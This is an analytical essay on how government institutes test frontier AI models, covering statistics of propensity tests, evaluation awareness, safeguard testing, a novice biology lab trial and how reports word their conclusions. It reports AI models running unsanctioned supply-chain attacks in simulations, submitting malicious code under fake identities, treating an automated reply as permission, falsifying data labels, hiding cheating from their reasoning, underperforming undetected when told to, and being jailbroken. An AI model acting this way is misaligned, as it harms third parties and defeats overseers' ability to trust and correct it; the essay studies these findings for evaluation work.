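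Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). GPT-5.5 completed none, though UK AISI ran fewer tests on it. Astra typically wrote malicious code for an outside project and submitted it under fake identities. It sometimes argued against accurate security reviews.

The testers then stated more clearly what the model was allowed to attack:

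| Source and scenarios | Original wording | Stricter wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system card | 60 of 499 runs (12%) | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| Constantin, the 10 scenarios most likely to trigger attacks | 26 of 50 (52%) | 4 of 49 (8%) |

In the first row, the original wording didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and the stricter wording more explicitly ruled it out. The card's 12 percent is well below the 29.2 percent that UK AISI published later in the month. The two figures may cover different scenarios or count different actions, so the drop within each row is more informative than the percentages themselves.

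The drop also shows how much a propensity result can depend on one detail of the set-up, even when the model is unchanged. A tester who had the resources for only 50 runs would have had about an 82 percent chance of seeing no violation with the stricter wording from the first row, but would almost certainly have seen at least one with the original wording.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Each time, the same automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the message was probably automated. The simulation therefore can't show whether a refusal from a human would have stopped it.

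In a fully simulated setting, testers can run a dangerous scenario hundreds of times without hurting anyone, and can change one condition and measure the effect. The 60 attacks show that this version of Astra, with its classifiers off, will sometimes carry out every step of such an attack without being asked. They leave open whether the attack would work, because language models played the reviewers who had to approve the code.

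It is harder to say whether Astra would do the same to real people. It often considered that its environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nobody is real, the finding is much weaker evidence of how it would treat real people. UK AISI called this the main limitation. But a model that attacks only what it believes to be fake is still dangerous if it is often wrong, and in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted.

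### Evaluation awareness

In the Astra simulations, the model's suspicion that it was being tested may have made it behave worse. If suspicion instead makes the model behave better, it casts more doubt on a test that finds no bad behavior.

Suppose a model suspects a test in a fraction *a* of test runs. It misbehaves at rate *p*ₛ when it suspects one and at rate *p*ᵤ when it doesn't. The rate the testers measure is

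*a* × *p*ₛ + (1 − *a*) × *p*ᵤ

If the model always recognises the test, *a* is 1 and *p*ᵤ drops out. Three hundred clean, independent runs would then put an upper limit of 1 percent on the rate of misbehaviour when the model suspects a test, but no limit on the rate when it doesn't. Three thousand runs would lower the first limit but still not provide the second. A model that always behaves well and a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would both pass, so in Bayesian terms a pass wouldn't change the odds between them.

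If the model suspected a test in only half of the 300 runs, the other 150 would still limit *p*ᵤ to about 2 percent. But testers can't sort the runs this way with any confidence. Usually their only evidence that a model suspects a test is a mention of it in the model's answer or written reasoning, and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

Model outputs mention the possibility of a test often enough to matter. When models could reason before answering, this happened in 36.3 percent of Souly and colleagues' cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 17.1 percent for the Opus 4.5 preview. The rate can also rise during training. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an increase from 2 to 20.6 percent over one experimental OpenAI training run.

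A year later, Apollo declined to draw a conclusion about Astra partly for this reason. According to OpenAI, Apollo had three days to test a near-final version, including two with high-throughput access and the model's reasoning visible. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent interval for Astra's rate is about 0.1 to 0.3 percent, so sampling error was not the problem. But across Apollo's environments, Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence that the model was aligned, or that it was misaligned.

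Astra may be much more honest than Sol, or it may be better at recognising Apollo's test. It might have helped to compare how often each model suspected it was being tested, but Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning. More runs of the same task would only have narrowed an interval that was already narrow.

Evaluation awareness can also undermine capability tests, because a model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a system with very high cyber ability that is rated medium risk because it held back. A test that finds no dangerous capability is therefore reliable only if the model was trying, which is a question of propensity. When researchers told Astra to underperform, OpenAI found that it could do so without being detected by its monitors, but this doesn't show that it would do so unprompted.

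### Ways to get better evidence

One response is to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use. Souly and colleagues modelled their set-up on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and compared the results with records of their colleagues using it. On everyday tasks, the best model identified the simulated session only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models still found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real use, perhaps partly because models probably don't do such high-stakes work yet. Souly and colleagues point out that this kind of suspicion need not invalidate a test, because the same task would raise the same suspicion in real use.

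OpenAI tried to make its test realistic by replaying 54,218 past internal coding tasks, with each model producing a new final turn. Its monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's. When a judge model was asked which of two versions was the original, it chose Astra's replay 42.6 percent of the time, not far below the 50 percent that would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Yet Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the replays, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. Even at Astra's low rate of severe flags, ten million similar tasks would produce about 6,300, though OpenAI cautions that outside users' tasks differ from its own. A government institute could run a test like this only if the developer shared its records.

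Comparing models on the same test avoids having to interpret an absolute rate. The comparison works if the test distorts every model's behaviour equally, which is doubtful when one model is more suspicious than another. In OpenAI's replays, Sol's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in only 2.8 percent of tasks. To control for test awareness, OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57 percent fewer severe flags than Sol. This check is useful, but it can't exclude tasks where a model suspected a test without saying so.

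Which model behaves better can also depend on the situation, so a claim that a model is better behaved than its predecessor needs to specify where that was tested. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking problems and planted a second, off-limits target in the surrounding test infrastructure. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. In UK AISI's simulations, which also involved hard hacking tasks and tempting shortcuts, Astra misbehaved more often, at 29.2 percent compared with Sol's 6.3 percent. Skill may explain part of the reversal, because UK AISI's figures count completed attacks and Astra is the more capable hacker. OpenAI's training had also penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and that training may have carried over to one test better than the other.

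Evidence from inside a model might eventually show whether it is trying to tell tests from real opportunities, which its behaviour alone can't show. Balesni and colleagues suggested in 2024 that researchers might develop methods for this, and evaluators would need deep access to the model to use them. Written reasoning is easier to examine but an unreliable substitute. In a study of cheating, which UK AISI defines as out-of-scope or prohibited action in pursuit of the task's goal, it found that models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning and didn't reliably admit to it when asked. Every model in the study attempted to cheat at least sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted it in 12.6 percent of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

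Monitoring after release covers situations that no tester thought to simulate. OpenAI now monitors all outside use of Astra in which the model operates tools. How much a clean record shows depends on how well the monitor detects failures, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's did. Monitoring also finds failures only once the model is in use.

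When monitoring catches a failure, testers can turn it into a new test, as UK AISI did for Astra. The institute believes it can scale this method up considerably. But the method starts from failures that have already happened, and UK AISI called spotting new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question".

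## From a test result to risk in the world

Even if a government institute draws out a model's full ability, and the model behaves as it would anywhere else, the result describes only one version of the model doing one set of tasks on one date. A statement about risk also has to cover other versions, real targets and the months ahead.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that pre-release tests often fail to predict how models behave in the real world, a problem they call the "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Another study, of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical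 setting, found that models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

### The version tested and the version released

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which the government's finding concerned different safeguards from those in the released product. UK AISI tested the model's cyber safeguards before the April launch. In six hours of expert work, it found a universal jailbreak, a single method that made the model produce forbidden material for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked.

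The institute's finding therefore applied to safeguards that OpenAI had since changed, and nobody in government had confirmed that the changes were enough. OpenAI says the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from a separate set of outside red-team campaigns. That is decent evidence about those attacks, but it does not establish whether UK AISI's jailbreak still worked after the updates.

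OpenAI also sells GPT-5.5 Pro, the same underlying model with a setting that does more computing in parallel. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro and tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could matter. GPT-5.5's results are probably a good proxy for whether Pro is rude, but they are a weaker one when they show no dangerous hacking ability, because extra computing has raised cyber scores so much in other tests.

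Models keep changing after release too. The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished a range that had defeated the earlier one only weeks before. Sometimes the successor gets no test from the same institute at all. In a letter published in September 2026, UK AISI said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute's results for Mythos 5 could not simply stand in for it. (In October the British AI minister said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but he did not list them all.)

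A developer can also change what a system can do without modifying the model, by connecting it to new tools or giving it wider permissions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a safeguard may never have been tested with the permissions and components used in deployment.

### When a result should lapse

Government test reports don't carry expiry dates, but *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at UK AISI, offers something close to one. In its example, the developer's evidence must always limit the risk one month ahead, because the developer is assumed to need no more than a month to notice and correct a growing risk. Clymer and colleagues call the month an arbitrary stand-in. The general principle is that the evidence must cover at least the time the developer needs to react, so a developer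 that needs three months to fix a problem can't rely on a one-month forecast.

No institute could repeat a full test every month for every model. It could instead say in advance which changes would make a result lapse, and these depend on the kind of result:

| Change after the test | The model showed a dangerous ability | Testers found no dangerous ability | Testers could not break the safeguards |
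|---|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint or more training | Probably still true | Lapses | Lapses |
| New tools or larger computing budgets | Still true | Lapses | Needs a new check |
| Changed safeguards | Still true | Still true | Lapses |
| A new public method of drawing out abilities or evading safeguards | Still true | Needs a new check | Needs a new check |

A finding that a model has an ability remains true after nearly any later change, because better tools rarely take an ability away. A finding that safeguards have no weaknesses is the most easily invalidated. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer retrains its filters every 24 hours, so the tested version may be replaced by the next day. Even unchanged safeguards can become less effective, because more people attack a public product than attacked the test version.

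### A laboratory trial with novices

Even a current result describes performance on tasks used as proxies for the real harm, and in biology many of these tasks are written questions. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models are now up to 90 percent better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. But good advice may not be enough for a beginner to complete the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people in a real laboratory.

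None of the participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could work alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received no protocols, and their only training was in safety and an introduction to language models. The study randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

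The tasks modelled the steps needed to make a virus from its known genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy. Four people in the model group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three. The difference was far from statistically significant.

This result doesn't show that the models had no effect. So few people finished that two more successes would have put the model group ahead. The 95 percent interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large reduction in success and a large increase.

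A trial's power is its chance of giving a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size, much like a test's sensitivity. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them, so 150 people seemed enough. But completion in the internet group was only 6.6 percent. At that rate, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12 percent. It would have missed a tripling of the odds about one time in four.

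Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the model group was ahead on 21 of them.

The researchers then pooled the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned before the trial. It estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate for completing the whole sequence of three core tasks was 1.32, so multiplying 1.42 across those tasks would overstate the effect. The interval for a typical task includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the estimated probability of some benefit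 is about 86 percent. The interval's upper end makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models more than tripled the chance of success for people like these on tasks like these.

### How well the tasks stand in for the harm

Hong and colleagues made the work easier in some ways than it would be for a real attacker. They supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA assembly, and did not ask anyone to join the separate tasks into one project. But participants could not study at home or ask another person for help, which made the work harder. A determined attacker might also use the models better than the participants did. Participants had only four hours of training with the models, and 40 percent of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their estimate as a worst case.

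Tests of the same general hazard give very different impressions depending on how close they come to the bench:

| What the testers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Models' advice on laboratory problems (AISI) | Up to 90% better than human experts |
| Novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks | 4.16 times as high with models as with the internet alone |
| Novices' success on a typical laboratory task (Hong and colleagues) | 1.42 times as likely with models (0.74–2.62) |
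| Novices' completion of the core laboratory sequence (Hong and colleagues) | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without |

The second row comes from a 2026 study described in the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The tests used different people, different measures and probably different models, so the table can't show how much of the drop comes from the move to physical work. Still, the pattern fits the trial, in which participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold the pipette.

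This suggests that a high score on written questions is only weak evidence that a novice could do the work. But the novice trial does not show that biology is safe from AI. People with some university training may gain more than novices do, since they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Automation could also remove the need for manual skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote and ran a protocol that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot. The novice trial had no robots, so it did not test this route.

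The trial also shows how long good evidence takes to produce. Its first session was on 26 June 2025, and the paper came out almost eight months later, on 18 February 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available before the eight weeks of laboratory work ended. In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, then GPT-5.6, then GPT-6 Astra in September, or roughly one new leading model every two months. At that pace, a trial as fast as this one would describe models three or four releases old when it was published.

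The trial's internet group shows what novices can do without AI. That is unlikely to change much between model releases, so this result will stay useful longer than the headline finding. A later study could use the group's completion rates to choose a realistic sample size.

### Attackers, safeguards and defenders

Even a precise estimate of uplift is only one input to an estimate of risk. Suppose that 1,000 people a year would seriously attempt some attack, that one in 1,000 would succeed without AI, and that a model triples each person's chance of success. The model would then add two successful attacks a year. If only ten people a year would try, the same model would add one successful attack every 50 years. Testers would get identical results in both cases, because uplift tests don't measure how many people would attempt an attack or how long they would keep trying.

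Clymer and colleagues build a more detailed version of this calculation. They combine a curve showing a novice's chance of success after a given amount of work with an estimate of how long novices would persist. The developer calculates the risk without the model and then with it, accounting for the time that users would lose to its safeguards. The difference is the risk that the model adds. Capability tests help to estimate the success curve for novices with the model, but the estimate of how long would-be attackers would persist has to come from expert judgement and other evidence.

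Tests of safeguards are most useful for estimating risk if they measure the effort needed to break them, such as "six hours of expert work", rather than just reporting that "UK AISI broke the safeguards". If a model would save an attacker months, six hours is a small obstacle. A novice might take far longer to find a jailbreak, or no time at all if somebody posts a universal one online. UK AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, so a simple pass or fail would have hidden a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart.

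The Last Ones also had no defenders, a gap that other tests of GPT-5.5 partly fill. In one of OpenAI's own scenarios, the model had to learn a network's detection rules and avoid tripping too many of them. GPT-5.5 passed and its two predecessors failed, but a pass required only one success in 16 attempts, and a real security team might well notice the failed attempts. The private evaluator Irregular found that GPT-5.5 succeeded 92 percent of the time on challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 54 percent of the time on challenges in evading detection.

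An attacker may also be a person working with a model. Help Net Security noted that UK AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy. A skilled person might supply the caution a model lacks, so the pair could pose more risk than a test of the model alone would suggest.

### Hazards nobody chose to test

If a government tested a model for ten hazards and correctly found none of them, its estimate of the risk from an eleventh would not change. A report lists the tests the government ran, and that list can look complete to readers who don't know what other tests were possible.

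Bengio and colleagues write that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model might fail, because a model has so many possible uses. One research team got past safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

UK AISI built a test for unsanctioned attacks only after such attacks had happened in July 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and AISI itself as the background to that test. In October, AISI (2026) published an investigation of how alignment failures had contributed to its own incident, so the July attacks were still raising new questions to test three months later.

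Incidents and near misses are therefore one of the few ways to find out what is missing from the list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the technology company G42, which expects to consider its own and the industry's near misses when deciding whether to monitor for further hazards. Other developers and governments can learn from a company's near misses only if the company reports them, and Bengio and colleagues describe a lack of incident reporting.

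Monitoring has a similar problem, since a monitor works best on the misbehaviour its designers anticipated. OpenAI measured this for the monitor that watches coding agents inside the company. On 21 real transcripts of serious misbehaviour (level 3 on a scale whose top level is 4), 97.6 percent of the monitor's ratings were level 3 or above. OpenAI then removed one category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions, to simulate an unforeseen kind. The monitor still rated 95 percent of the serious cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they might never see more than half of the cases of a new kind of serious misbehaviour. OpenAI says it is developing further stages to escalate unusual cases with lower ratings.

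### Combining the evidence in a safety case

Clymer and colleagues' example of a safety case puts these different kinds of evidence into one argument. It assumes that the model has a dangerous ability, so the argument rests on safeguards instead of inability. The top claim is that the assistant does not raise a class of risk above a chosen threshold, and several narrower claims have to hold for it to follow:

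| Claim | What a government test could contribute | What else the case needs |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant adds risk only by helping novices along one known route | Results for the other hazards it tested | Threat modelling and incident data |
| The deployed safeguards are at least as strong as the tested ones | A test of the final configuration | Records of later changes |
| The red team is more capable than the average novice attacker | Expert attackers, some with secret knowledge of real threats | Evidence about who the attackers are |
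| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Realistic tests of behaviour | Monitoring after release |
| Risk will stay below the threshold for the next month | A dated estimate of the effort needed to break in | Continued red-teaming, rewards for reported flaws, and fast repairs |

The GPT-5.5 test would have left the second row without government evidence. OpenAI could have used its outside red-team campaigns instead, but then the case would have rested on evidence that OpenAI had commissioned.

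A single government test can show that a safety case fails, but it can't establish that the whole case holds. Suppose that the argument needs all five claims, that each is 90 percent likely to be true, and that they are independent. The chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. An excellent test that raised one claim to 99 percent would raise the total to only 65 percent, while a test that showed one claim to be false would invalidate the argument until the developer repaired it. These numbers are invented, and real claims are not independent. An invalid argument also no longer rules out harm, though harm may not follow.

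Developers already combine evidence in roughly this way, though with less structure. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI therefore placed them below its Critical level and argued that safeguards tailored to each model were enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. GPT-5.6 Sol's later failures on Zero Energy are consistent with OpenAI's finding and support the part of its argument about ability, but they don't test whether the safeguards would hold.

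The threshold is also open to question. According to Bengio and colleagues, no established mechanism exists for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

A safety case also has to be updated as the system changes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the foundations of existing work on AI safety cases and calls for "through-life consideration" of a system's capabilities. Clymer and colleagues do some of this by having the red team keep attacking after launch, using whatever new methods appear on social media and black markets. If the estimated risk starts to approach the threshold, the developer must strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the assistant. For a government test to remain part of a safety case, someone would have to check after each change whether the result still applied, and repeat the test if it didn't.

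## How government reports word their conclusions and how readers take them

A company deciding whether to adopt a model, or an official deciding whether to restrict it, will probably read about the test result in a summary, a developer's system card or a headline. The testers' caveats are mostly in the full report. Some of these caveats matter little, but others should change the reader's decision.

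### The joint reports of 2024

In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which later became CAISI, published its first joint test report with UK AISI (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The two institutes had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, hacking, software development and the strength of its safeguards. In December they published a similar report on OpenAI's o1, without safeguard tests (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

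Both reports begin with nearly the same disclaimer, that readers should not take the results as a sign that a system is "safe or appropriate for release" and that the tests are only a "partial assessment" of what the model can do. Both also mention a "limited period of access" before release, which could mean two days or two months. These sentences describe government testing in general, and would have read the same if the tests of Sonnet or o1 had been much better or much worse.

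Other caveats are specific to the model, and some show which way the result is likely to be wrong. The institutes had tuned their prompts and tools mainly for Sonnet, which may have raised its scores relative to other models. On 40 public hacking challenges, Sonnet solved 13 and the best reference model solved 14. Since Sonnet didn't come out ahead even with this help, the result is decent evidence against a great leap on tasks of that kind. On UK AISI's "cybersecurity apprentice" tasks, Sonnet led by 36 percent to 29, but that lead might come from the tuning.

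The conclusion about o1 probably erred in the other direction, by understating the model's ability. The early version that the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff adjusted the prompts and added ways to recover from errors, but they warned that a better-optimised version might do better on many tests. US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the public summary, concluded that o1 was "largely" on par with the reference models, apart from some extra ability in cryptography. Since the tested version had known faults, "at least on par" would be a safer reading. "Largely" also obscures a big gap on UK AISI's software engineering tasks, where o1 scored 50 percent and the best reference model scored 67. The tool faults may well explain part of that gap.

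In both tests the institutes spent far less than it would have cost to pay a person to do the tasks, so they wrote that the results "may understate" what the models could achieve. To use this caveat, a reader would need to know how much less they spent, and on which tasks. The reports also show error bars of one standard error. For a score of about a third on 40 tasks, that is roughly 7 percentage points either way, and a 95 percent interval would be about twice as wide. The o1 report adds that the error bars don't include any difference that another agent design would have made.

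### DeepSeek, and the later British reports

On 1 May 2026, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Its main conclusion was that the model's capabilities lag the frontier by "about 8 months". CAISI based this figure on a comparison with reference models and explained its method.

CAISI treated models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

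σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On its published scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, give or take 28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 with the same margin. The gap of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds on a given task are about 12 times as high.

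The report includes several things that the 2024 reports lacked or gave less clearly. CAISI states its token budgets, uses 95 percent intervals, and says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science test to check that it had set the model up correctly. Without that check, a suspicious reader might wonder whether an American agency had run a Chinese model badly, because DeepSeek's self-reported results put the model level with American models only about two months old.

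The eight-month figure is an average that weights five subjects equally. In mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three benchmarks. On a private test of abstract reasoning, it scored 46 percent to Opus's 63 percent. For a reader worried about hacking, the single cyber benchmark is more relevant than the average. DeepSeek scored 32 percent on it to Opus's 46 percent, though CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from only a subset of the tasks.

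CAISI did not include a safety disclaimer like the one from 2024. Perhaps a report that only compares abilities doesn't need one, but "eight months behind" can easily sound reassuring. If the leading models were already dangerous eight months ago, then this model, which anyone can download and which now matches what they could do then, is dangerous too.

CAISI had used similar wording in November 2025 for another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which it called the most capable model from a Chinese developer at its release but still behind the leading American models. CAISI uses this format because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it, according to its parent body, NIST, to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models.

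UK AISI's later reports mostly attach their caveats to particular claims. It tied "at least capable", its verdict on Claude Mythos Preview, to weakly defended networks, and its paper on Zero Energy lists the conditions of the test. A security manager can compare such a list with their own network. (Not all of the wording is so careful. The institute's 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* put models "up to" 90 percent better than experts at laboratory troubleshooting, which gives the best case and leaves the typical one open.)

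This kind of precision is easier when the model succeeds. UK AISI reported a clean result on sabotage and described the test's gaps, but it had not been able to measure the test's sensitivity, the number a reader would most want.

### What a reader can do with each hedge

Most hedges in these reports serve one of five purposes, and each relates mainly to one claim in the ladder at the beginning.

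| What the hedge does | Example | Claim it bears on | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits the scope | "narrow set of domains" (US AISI and UK AISI, on Sonnet) | Release is acceptably safe | Look for other evidence on the missing hazards, if the testers name them |
| Discloses short access | "limited period of access" (US AISI and UK AISI, on o1) | The model cannot do more than this | Very little without the number of days |
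| Gives a lower bound | "at least capable" (UK AISI, on Mythos Preview) | The model can do at least this | Prepare for that ability now |
| Compares with a reference model | "about 8 months" (CAISI, on DeepSeek) | The model does more, or less, than another | Use what is already known about the older model |
| Declines to judge safety | "safe or appropriate for release" (both 2024 reports) | Release is acceptably safe | Reject any attempt to present the test as approval |

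None of the examples in the table comes from a test of whether a model will refrain from harmful behaviour, so their hedges are not about that question.

The most prominent hedge in the 2024 reports is the statement that they do not judge whether the model is safe. If a developer claimed that two governments had found its model safe, a customer could rebut the claim by pointing to the first page. The hedge does not help readers decide whether a model is more worrying than the last one, but the caveats about Sonnet's tuning and o1's faulty tool calls do, because readers can tell from them which way to adjust the score.

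A report's stated limits are most useful when they specify what is missing. Describing methods as "preliminary" or "evolving" doesn't do that. The summaries of both 2024 tests state that UK AISI withheld its biology findings, so readers know that the published biology results come from one of the two institutes and that the other has information it isn't sharing.

### One result rewritten

"Largely on par with the reference models" means that the institutes looked for a jump in ability and, outside cryptography, didn't see one. For US AISI's part of the hacking test, the published numbers are enough to work out how big a jump the testers could have missed.

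US AISI gave each model ten attempts at each of the 40 challenges and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. An attempt failed if the model had produced 100 messages without submitting the answer. On this count o1 solved 18 challenges and the best reference model 14. Since o1 also solved everything that any reference model solved, the two differ on four challenges, all in o1's favour. (The reference models solved 15 between them, which is why US AISI credited o1 with three that no other model completed.)

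If the two models were equally able, each challenge that separated them would be as likely to favour one as the other. The chance that all four would favour the same model is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5 percent, which is too high to rule out luck. With six out of six the chance falls to about 3 percent. So even if no challenge went the other way, o1 needed to solve six more than its rival, a lead of 15 percentage points, before the result would pass the usual 5 percent standard. To have an 80 percent chance of seeing a lead that large, the true gain would have to be about 19 points. (This treats the 40 challenges as a random sample of similar ones, which is generous.)

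The institutes could then have written something like this:

> We tested a pre-release version of o1 on 40 public hacking challenges over [number] days. This version had known faults in its use of tools and lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. It had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and we did not try higher limits. It solved 18 challenges, and the best reference model solved 14. Our test had an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 19 percentage points and could easily have missed a smaller one. On any one of the 22 challenges that o1 failed, its success rate could still be as high as 26 percent.

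The blank is there because the public summary mentions only a limited period. The 26 percent comes from the earlier zero-failure calculation and is the limit for ten failures out of ten.

The rewritten version is longer than the original phrase but still short enough for a summary. "On par" suggests that the testers compared the models and found them about equal. The rewrite shows that o1 did better in this test and that the test could have missed a substantial improvement. Someone responsible for a network might reasonably ask for a larger test before relaxing.

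### From the report to the card and the headline

Some caveats weaken within the institutes' own publications. The technical report on Sonnet warns that its comparison between models "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities". The public summary of the same test, US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, says the comparisons are "intended only to assess the relative capability improvements" of the new model. Anyone who read only the summary would think the test supported roughly the kind of comparison the report warned against. The summary does keep several other caveats. It calls the findings preliminary, warns that small differences may fall within the margin of error, and says that the safeguard results cannot on their own determine the model's risks.

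The technical report shows o1 tied with the best reference model at 46 percent on UK AISI's apprentice tasks, but the public summary lists o1 at 36 percent. This doesn't change the main conclusion, though a reader who saw only the summary would think o1 was ten points behind the best reference model.

Developers' system cards have sometimes contained much less detail. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentioned the joint test of Sonnet as part of a "continued effort to partner with external experts". OpenAI's o1 system card used the same words, adding that the institutes had tested "a version of" the model and that their evaluations were "not included in this report". The phrase "a version of" is a proper hedge, but readers could easily miss it.

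The institutes published their own report on Sonnet 28 days after the model's release, and their report on o1 13 days after. For four weeks, customers could learn that two governments had tested Sonnet, but they could not yet read the finding that jailbreaks could "routinely" get round the safeguards tested. Knowing only that the tests had taken place gave a better impression of the model than the finding would have. Neither passage claims that a government had approved the model, so any reassurance came from readers' own assumptions.

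Anthropic said that UK AISI had tested the earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, but did not describe the institute's access. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* inferred that the institute had received "maximally shallow access", reasoning that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. The post called this "better than nothing", but warned that users with more time and later techniques might find dangerous abilities that the testers had missed. The inference about access could be wrong, and Anthropic could have made it unnecessary by describing the access in a sentence.

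Press coverage of these results has varied in accuracy. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks and explained that the institutes had run separate tests. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* left "about" out of the headline but included it in the text, and explained that the lag was on CAISI's aggregate measure. Infosecurity Magazine's coverage of the Zero Energy range was less accurate, because it compared the Astra models with Mythos Preview, which the testers had not run on that range.

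Readers can also draw alarming conclusions from a cautious report. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* that the Sonnet results raised "alarming questions" about AI safety. It had some grounds for this, since the safeguards had failed and the model, given the right tools, had beaten human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. But those questions were one of eight categories in the benchmark, and without tools Sonnet was well below the experts in every category that US AISI tested except reading data from tables.

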